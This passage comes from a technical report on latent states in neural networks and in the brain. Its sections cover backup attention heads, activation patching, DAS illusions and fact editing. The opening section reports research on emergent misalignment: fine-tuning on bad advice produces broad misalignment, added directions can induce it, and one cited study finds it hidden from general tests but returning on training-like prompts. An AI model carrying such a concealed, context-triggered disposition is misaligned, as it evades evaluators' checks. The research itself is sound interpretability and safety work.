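Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. The directions therefore seem to matter more for forming the tendency than for expressing it later, though the later intervention may have been weaker. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after training also failed. In one, Nadaf made the edited model misaligned again by adding the directions, which took the same strength as in the unedited model.

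The study doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation for the result of removal during training. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0. If it couldn't represent a reckless speaker at all, it may never have learned the narrow habit, so there would have been nothing to spread. The random directions are also an imperfect control because they probably carried less of the model's normal activity.

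In the one model studied, the directions existed before the bad examples, and adding these directions was enough to produce broad misalignment without changing the weights. That model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the findings don't show whether the directions date from its original training on text.

Misalignment from fine-tuning can also depend on context. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which the misalignment disappeared from general tests but returned on prompts that resembled the training examples. Further training had left those models with a new stored disposition that the old training context activated.

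## Does a disturbance wake a latent state or reveal one already at work?

Researchers sometimes look for latent states by disturbing a system. They remove or stimulate one part and see whether another part that had seemed idle starts to affect the result. If it does, the disturbance may have activated something dormant, or the second part may have been active all along and the first measurements missed it. This question has come up for attention heads in language models and for short-term memories in the brain. In both cases, later work found more activity before the disturbance than the original studies suggested.

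### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small uses its 144 attention heads to supply a missing name. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and then stops after "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the final position and copy it to the output. On average, the model's logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name.

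The researchers then knocked out all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about other people. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. They picked out the eight most influential of these heads and called them backup name movers. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

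Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more.

The researchers measured compensation by comparing two effects of removing a component. The **direct effect** is how much the output changes when every other component keeps its original value. The **total effect** is how much it changes when the later components can respond. If the later components compensate, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

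A 70% recovery can come about in two ways. In this invented example, component A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and component B responds when someone removes A:

| Case | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup, model intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B is a backup, A removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B is a counterweight, model intact | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| B is a counterweight, A removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

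In both cases, removing A has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −0.6, but only the backup takes over A's function. The counterweight was already opposing A and stops when A is removed. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know what B was doing in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues found that a disturbance can either wake a latent state or reveal one already at work. Even without a disturbance, late MLPs often lower the logit of the model's top token, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the token is removed. When they removed attention at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs rather than from other attention layers.

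### How idle are the backup heads?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for heads that become important only after the name movers are gone. They removed each of the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without its name movers. If $E(u)$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions when they remove head $u$, its score is

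$$\text{score}(u) = E_{\text{without name movers}}(u) - E_{\text{intact}}(u)$$

They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, to check how well this score and several others picked out the eight known backups.

| Heads ranked by | Name movers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Present | 0.60 |
| Effect of removing the head | Removed | 0.76 |
| Growth in that effect | Both | 0.94 |
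| How closely its activity follows the name movers' | Present | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Present | 0.96 |

The contrast between 0.60 and 0.94 suggests that the backups are hidden until someone removes the name movers. The growth also depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40.

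But the last two rows show that the backups are easy to find in the intact model with a different measurement, since they already attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do. That measurement requires knowing what a name mover does, so it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar circuit. Still, the score of 0.60 is low both because the heads are inactive and because single removals are an insensitive test.

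The backups also have a small effect before the disturbance. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps and measured how much the right name lost when they removed one backup as well:

| Name movers weakened by | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from removing a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The loss was above zero from the start and grew in nearly equal steps, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

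The backups' response does help preserve the right name's lead, though. Removing the name movers reduced that lead from 2.57 to 2.29 in these experiments. When the researchers also held the eight backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

The backups account for only about half of the compensation. The next table shows how much each group of heads directly added to the right name's lead:

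| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 others | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

In the intact model, the other 133 heads together pushed against the right name. Much of their contribution to the recovery came from no longer doing so.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from connections that affect the output all the time. To test this, they varied the strength of the disturbance instead of simply removing a component. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on the other, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. On the first prompt, they set the neuron to

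$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, $\lambda = 0$ removes the signal that distinguishes the prompts, and $\lambda = -1$ swaps in the value from the other prompt.

On this scale, ordinary ways of removing a component can give uneven doses. If the activations are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3, and setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −3. This reverses the signal and triples its strength rather than just removing it. An intervention can therefore cause effects that ordinary inputs would not. Patching may do the same when it activates dormant directions.

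The proposed law is that a later component's contribution to the right answer changes along a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes when the signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

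For true statements, the fitted line for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B is $-0.33 - 0.73\lambda$. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and −0.33 when the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$). Both values count against the right answer, but someone who measured only the change of 0.73 would mistake it for a repair.

In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers disturbed the one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth.

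The lines were fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested at 0.5 and −0.5, where they explained 65 to 91% of the variation. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements worked better, so the response is smooth but not exactly straight. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the linear law fails.

### Does the law cover the backup heads?

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues disturbed two of the three name movers and studied ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. In the table, 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10. Negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already identified, are heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to.

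| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Slope $\gamma_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |

The largest response by far comes from a head already known to oppose the answer. Gong and colleagues don't count head 11.6 as a known backup, so the law covers four of their eight known backups. Two others, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no clear response. The remaining two are in the same layer as the disturbed heads, so the disturbance can't reach them.

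Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup. They found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers were missing. The studies may disagree about this head because they disturbed different sets of name movers and measured contributions differently. The count of seven is also uncertain, since all ten heads passed the test for a nonzero slope when the reference point was set another way.

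The word "counterweight" is also misleading for some of these heads. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, not that it originally opposed the answer. Head 10.0 has a negative slope, although it is one of the original name movers and helps to produce the right name. In the invented example, the backup and the counterweight would have the same slope if both responded gradually, and would differ only in what they contribute at $\lambda = 1$. Gong and colleagues measured a contribution of +0.57 there for the eight backups together, which means that as a group they supported the answer.

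The evidence fits neither account completely. The backup heads contribute a little in the intact model and more as the name movers weaken, so they are not idle parts that switch on after damage. But most of the evidence that repair is only the release of an opposing force comes from other components, such as head 10.7 and the neurons in the larger models.

Under this report's working definition, removing a head is not an activating condition, because it can't happen in ordinary use. Doses between 1 and −1 are more relevant, since they keep the disturbed component within the range it covers on ordinary prompts. The backup heads might therefore contribute more when a text activates the name movers weakly, and this tendency would be a stored disposition.

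### Memories without firing

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. In the traditional account, neurons that represent an item keep firing until the person no longer needs it. In the activity-silent account, the neurons can stop firing because the item remains stored in their connections to other neurons, called synapses.

*Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposed mechanism. When a person sees an item, the neurons that respond to it fire, and calcium builds up at their synapses. For the next second or so, each new spike has a stronger effect on the neurons it reaches. This leaves a trace of the item even if all the neurons fall silent.

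A burst of input that contains no information about the item could then bring the memory back. Suppose the synapses of the neurons that responded to the item have a strength of 1.5, while all other synapses have a strength of 1. Without input, no signals pass through either group, and a recording shows no difference between them. If every neuron then fires equally, the first group has 1.5 times the effect of the others, and a recording can detect the memory again.

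Two well-known experiments seemed to show that a disturbance can wake a latent state. In 2016, Rose and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the brain. In 2017, Wolff and colleagues showed people a brief, uninformative visual stimulus, or "ping", while they remembered the orientations of patterns. Both studies recorded the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). In the 2017 study, a decoder could read an orientation that a person was attending to, but could read one set aside for later only after the ping. Even then, it could not read orientations that the person no longer needed.

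The last result was already hard to explain with the synaptic account. In the existing models, any item that makes neurons fire leaves a trace, whether or not the person will need it, so a ping should also have revealed the discarded orientations.

### The reanalysis

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalyzed the 2017 recordings, from which Wolff and colleagues had decoded the raw voltage. Barbosa and colleagues decoded alpha power, the strength of a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second. From it they could decode the unattended orientations throughout the delay, including before the ping, but not the discarded ones.

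They also smoothed the raw voltage signal and pooled the data from all participants. This gave suggestive evidence for unattended orientations just before the ping ($p = 0.06$) and none for discarded ones ($p = 0.48$). They then separated the recording sessions by how well the decoder worked early in the delay. In the better sessions, the decoder could read the unattended orientations right up to the ping, and only these sessions showed a "reactivation" afterwards.

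The voltage results are fairly weak on their own. The test on the better sessions just before the ping gave $p = 0.039$, and all of these tests were one-sided. The alpha result is stronger, but alpha power and voltage may reflect different processes. The reanalysis shows that the memories in this experiment were not electrically silent, although they could also have had a synaptic trace.

If the memory was active all along, the ping must have made it easier to read without waking it. The ping may have reduced the noise, since halving the noise doubles the signal-to-noise ratio without changing the signal. Or it may have strengthened a pattern of firing that was already there.

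Barbosa and colleagues tested these ideas by measuring how much the EEG varied from trial to trial. In a simulation of the synaptic account, a ping increased this variation because it revived the memory in only some trials, whereas in a simulation with continuous firing, a ping reduced it. The visual ping also reduced the variation in the real recordings, which favours continuous firing.

The magnetic pulse did the opposite and increased the variation. Unlike the visual ping, it also affects how well people remember. Barbosa and colleagues therefore think it may have revived silent memories, but they add that small differences in where the experimenters held the magnetic coil could also have increased the variation.

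### Working memory in 2025

Newer recordings from inside the brain also showed no complete silence. Mozumder and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember where a square had flashed on a screen. They typically recorded well over a hundred neurons at once, so they could check whether all the neurons coding for a location fell silent at the same time.

To find out, they looked for long gaps between spikes across a group of neurons. They then mixed spikes from different trials, which removes any coordination within a trial, and compared the gaps. If the neurons shared silent periods, the real data would have longer gaps than the mixed data. It did not, and the firing was somewhat more regular than chance would predict.

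The information in the firing did fluctuate, however. At times a decoder could not confidently identify the location the monkey was remembering, even though the neurons kept firing. During these "off states", the neurons' preference for particular locations was about 78% weaker than during "on states". Off states in the prefrontal cortex partly coincided with those in the parietal cortex, and they were linked to errors.

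Synaptic traces might carry the memory through these gaps, and Mozumder and colleagues accept that they may play a role. Their study covers only memory for locations, and in December 2025 they still described the wider debate as unresolved. The evidence now favours continuing activity for memories that a person or animal still needs, perhaps supported by synaptic traces.

### How to establish silence

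To show that a disturbance woke a latent state, researchers need to measure the supposedly silent state before the disturbance, using a method that could detect weak activity. Finding no signal is weak evidence of silence if the test was likely to miss one. For example, if a real signal is only as large as the standard error of the measurement, a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold will miss it about 74% of the time. Even a test that can detect an attended memory may miss an unattended one, because the unattended memory's signal may be weaker.

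An active state can also seem silent if researchers test the wrong condition or use the wrong measure. In one trial, Mozumder and colleagues found raised firing in 57 of 60 short time windows while the monkey was remembering the location that the recorded neurons favoured. In another trial at the same site, with a different location, they found it in only one window. If they had tested only the second location, they might have concluded that the memory was silent. Similarly, the backup heads in GPT-2 looked unimportant when researchers removed heads one at a time, but were easy to find by measuring their attention.

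For some components, no measurement of their effect in the intact system would be sensitive enough. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose the output is

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal, and $b$ is the backup's activation. With $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so the backup looks exactly like a component that does nothing. With $q = 0$, the output is $b$. Only a disturbance, or knowledge of how the parts are connected, can reveal the difference.

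In a language model, researchers can read the connections from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the output weights of the disturbed neurons matched the input weights of later components. In the four larger models, the closeness of this match correlated with the size of the components' responses, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.82. The method needs no disturbance, but researchers have to run the model to find out whether a component helps or opposes the answer.

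## When does an experiment create the state it claims to find?

Researchers often copy part of an activation from one run into another to find out which direction carries a piece of information. The result mixes two states, and perhaps no ordinary input would produce it. A training procedure that picks the direction by its effect on the output may pick one that works through a pathway the network doesn't use on any of the experiment's inputs.

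### Learning which direction to copy

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations at the same place in runs A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. To patch run B from run A along $v$, an experimenter replaces only the component along $v$:

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

If $v$ carries the information of interest, the model should now behave as if that information came from run A, though finding $v$ is the hard part.

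Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which part of an activation to swap between runs. The experimenter first proposes a simple algorithm that the network might implement. The algorithm predicts how the output should change if one of its variables took its value from another input. DAS then rotates the activation, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the other input's run, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

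One of their examples shows why the rotation matters. A small network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It rotates the pair by 20° to get two neurons, adds them, and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the answer stays "false", although changing p to 1 should make it "true". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, swaps in the value of p, and rotates back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true".

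In a larger network that compared pairs of objects, DAS matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on untrained networks that could only guess. DAS achieved nothing in small networks, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They treated this test as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but the results for large layers suggest that it sometimes can.

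### A pathway that neither run uses

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how an experiment on a trained model can create the state it claims to find. This requires both a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect downstream, and a **dormant direction**, which could change the output but doesn't vary between the inputs being compared.

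Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output is 3 times the second. Run A is at $(1, 0)$ and run B is at $(-1, 0)$, so both give 0. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant in both runs. The two runs differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching B from A along $v$ adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to B. This moves B to $(0, 1)$, where the output is 3.

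| What the experimenter copies from A into B | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Component along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The patch picks up a difference along the disconnected coordinate and writes part of it into the dormant coordinate. Someone who saw only the output of 3 might conclude that the network uses this direction to tell A from B, although the network gives the same output for both.

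Transformer MLP layers can have many disconnected dimensions, along which activations can change without affecting the layer's output. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected.

### The missing name again

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict a missing name. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the final position that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Name mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name.

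The researchers used DAS to look for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries it to the name movers, and in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute very little. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappeared. When this figure is above 100%, the wrong name is usually ahead.

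| What they copied | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the residual stream is fully disconnected, so in that column "disconnected" means that the three name movers don't read it.)

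Copying the MLP's whole state slightly increased the right name's lead, but copying only one direction cut it by nearly half. Most of that reduction depended on the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. The effect of copying the residual stream direction hardly depended on its disconnected part, and other tests supported the view that the model uses that direction.

The researchers then trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This worked even better than the original direction. The effect therefore seems to depend on the layer's position between heads that write the signal and heads that read it, not on anything the layer has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions to exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input already contains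 the signal, so its neurons' activations vary with the signal, and its output weights can write in the direction that the later component reads.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

A similar mechanism may explain a puzzle about fact editing. Meng and colleagues made their Eiffel Tower edit with a method called ROME, which changes one MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that two vectors, $a$ and $b$, define the whole change. If the neurons' activations are $x$, the layer's output changes by

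$$(b \cdot x)\,a$$

The method chooses $b$ so that $b \cdot x$ is large when the text mentions the tower, and $a$ so that adding it leads the model to output "Rome". This formula does not require the layer to have stored the tower's location beforehand.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works better at the layers where the fact is located. They located 652 facts in GPT-J by adding noise to the subject and then restoring activations, as Kulumba and colleagues later did with Gaperon's trigger. They then edited the facts at different layers. At every layer they tried except the last, edits achieved on average over 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

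Makelov and colleagues point out that a rank-one edit reads one direction, $b$, and writes another, $a$. A patch must use the same direction, $v$, for both, so a misleading $v$ combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can reasonably use a dormant pathway, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

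Editing sometimes works best in the same layers where tracing locates the facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The layers where tracing located facts and the layers where editing worked best agreed almost perfectly in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in the other (0.33).

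The original fact may also remain in the weights as a stored disposition after the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concludes that ROME and a related method add a strong signal that draws later attention away from the original fact without erasing it. A mask that can reverse such edits cut their success from 98% to 38% when the researchers applied it before editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) likewise found that attention and MLPs in the middle layers suppress the original answer after an edit.

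### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They agree that the patches work as described but call the results "simply discoveries about distributed representations".

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that a genuine direction can have a disconnected part too. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the one that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues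 accept.

That figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, the short vector gives an output of 1.8. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it removes the loss. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't work in the toy network, because the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes it. The network has a single output, so only one direction is fully connected, and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that same direction.

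Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. The right name's average lead of about 3.5 logits means odds of 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that lead would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change for one direction in one layer. The objection to Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments on facts is stronger, because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Training may have fitted the direction only to produce that particular answer.

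The deeper disagreement is about how to describe a network whose parts have effects that cancel. In the two-coordinate example, copying along one diagonal gives 3 and copying along the other gives −3. The network could be described as having two pathways that always cancel, or as having no pathway in use. Makelov and colleagues think the second description is more plausible for the MLP, because the effect appears even with random weights. They also think near-perfect cancellation in so many layers would be surprising. They admit that this assumes MLPs and attention heads are natural units, because rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Wu and colleagues think a network can have several correct descriptions, and they would count well-supported examples as "evidence of latent causal structure".

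Under the working definition, a patching experiment finds a latent state if some ordinary input would also move the activation along the dormant direction, and creates the state if only a patch can. Neither paper settles which is the case, because "dormant" describes the direction only on the inputs in the experiment.

### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to measure the problem, though not to settle the dispute, by comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so no training objective can have shaped its result.

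Let $\Delta = x_A - x_B$ be the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the state. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output responds in a straight line, patching along $v$ changes the output by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$. Copying the whole state changes it by $w \cdot \Delta$. For any full set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

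$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot v_i)(v_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, where $w = (0, 3)$ and $\Delta = (2, 0)$, the two diagonals contribute 3 and −3, which sum to 0.

A direction can produce a larger effect without isolating a variable more cleanly. Suppose the variable changes the state by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching along $\Delta$ gives an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole state. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ gives 1.21, because it leaves out the part of $\Delta$ perpendicular to that direction, which would contribute −0.21.

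The halfway direction always has the largest first-order effect for a single pair of inputs. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$, and is less than 90°, its effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This ratio is 1 when the two point the same way and about 3.4 when they are 80° apart. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the last state before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7°. This suggests that a part can usually exceed the whole by a wide margin.

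### The objective chooses the size of the effect

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the predicted answer. This loss therefore favours directions that push the output further than changing the input would.

In the main example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a favourable film review, and the experimenters patch in activations from an unfavourable one. They measure the log-odds that the model calls the film "terrible" rather than "great". They call the effect of replacing the whole review the total effect, and copying the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect. Patching only the DAS direction had 2.98 times the total effect. Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the median ratio ranged from 1.64 to 3.00.

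Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, so that training penalised the squared distance from the total effect. The median result was within 3.0% of the total effect, which is expected because training aimed for that value. But the same method, starting from the same directions, can produce either one or three times the total effect, so the larger result can't be a pure measurement of the network.

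The excess also appears inside the network. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared. In the film review, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while the DAS direction produced 86%. When the researchers held later attention weights at their original values, 89% of the DAS effect disappeared, which shows that the direction had worked mainly by drawing more attention to that word.

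When the objective's target was the total effect, nearly as much excess remained as with cross-entropy, because most places in a network produce only a fraction of that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. These places fit the description of a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz also compare them to the hidden pathways that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, which open when an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. Most effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total.

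The same problem affects published rankings of methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. At least part of this lead arises because DAS is trained to produce those effects.

### Comparing with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the text, and use the larger result.
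2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about that place.
3. If only the learned direction has an effect, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

They also suggest repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to find out how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

The check would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2, whose effect was 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole state. But it would also have flagged the residual-stream direction, whose effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, even though Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the model uses that direction. In their toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The check can therefore show that an effect is too large, but it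 can't identify the right direction.

Whole-state patching can also miss real effects, because it shows only the sum when two of them cancel, and backup heads can hide the loss of a component. Inside the network, the check covers at most two parts of the text at a time, so it misses effects that depend on three or more. The theory behind the check is first-order, and DAS sometimes exceeded the predicted maximum inside the network, mostly through attention.

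The choice of inputs also limits what an experiment can show about latent states. Whole-state patching transfers only what differs between two runs. If neither run meets a stored disposition's activating condition, copying the whole state will usually have no effect, just as if the disposition didn't exist. In the gate from the first section, for example, swapping states between two runs without the cue changes nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't settle whether ordinary inputs can activate the pathways that their learned directions use. Finding such an input would show that a pathway is latent in the network and not a product of the experiment.

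## What separates a latent state from an arbitrary relabelling?

An observer with enough freedom in how they label a system's states can find almost any computation in almost any system. In the first section's example, someone labelled a sum of −0.5 a suppressed urge to answer 2. Philosophers described the general problem long before anyone tried to interpret language models.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. In 1992, John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. The philosopher Shagrir explains that these claims threaten the theory that having a mind means having the right computational organisation, because they imply that a rock has the same organisation as a person.

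### A stone that counts

A two-bit counter steps through the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose a stone cools one evening and someone records its temperature every minute:

| Minute | Temperature | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 °C | 00 | 11 |
| 1 | 23.7 °C | 01 | 10 |
| 2 | 23.5 °C | 10 | 01 |
| 3 | 23.4 °C | 11 | 00 |

The stone counted up from 0 to 3 under the first translation and down from 3 to 0 under the second. There are 24 ways to pair four temperatures with four counter states, and the stone fits them all equally well. The observer can also fit a program that returns to an earlier state by giving two temperatures the same label, and a longer program by taking more readings.

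The stone can also be replaced. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the changing shadow of a falling leaf. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, uses the whole numbers, pairing step $N$ of any program with the number $N$. Such a mapping only lists the program's steps. To find the label for the thousandth reading, the observer has to run the program on something else.

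### Chalmers's reply

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) rejected Putnam's argument and gave a stricter account of implementation. As Shagrir describes it, this account requires the object to reliably mirror every transition the automaton could make, including those that did not occur.

Suppose the counter has a switch and advances only when the switch is on. With four states and two switch positions, there are eight transitions to check, and the stone made only three of them that evening. To implement this counter, the stone would also need something that works as the switch. At 23.5 °C, for example, it would have to cool to 23.4 °C with the switch on and stay at 23.5 °C with it off. The recorded temperatures give no evidence that it would.

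Chalmers also required the parts of a computational state to correspond to parts of the object. A single temperature can't implement the counter's two bits, because each bit would need its own part of the stone, so that one could change without the other.

Brown argues against this reply that even automata whose states have parts are trivially easy to implement if they are finite and take no input. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop objects to Chalmers's appeal to events that never happened, because consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen, while computation depends on what could have happened. This may be a serious problem for a computational theory of consciousness, but it doesn't affect latent states, because the working definition identifies them by what a network would do under other conditions.

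### Causal abstraction

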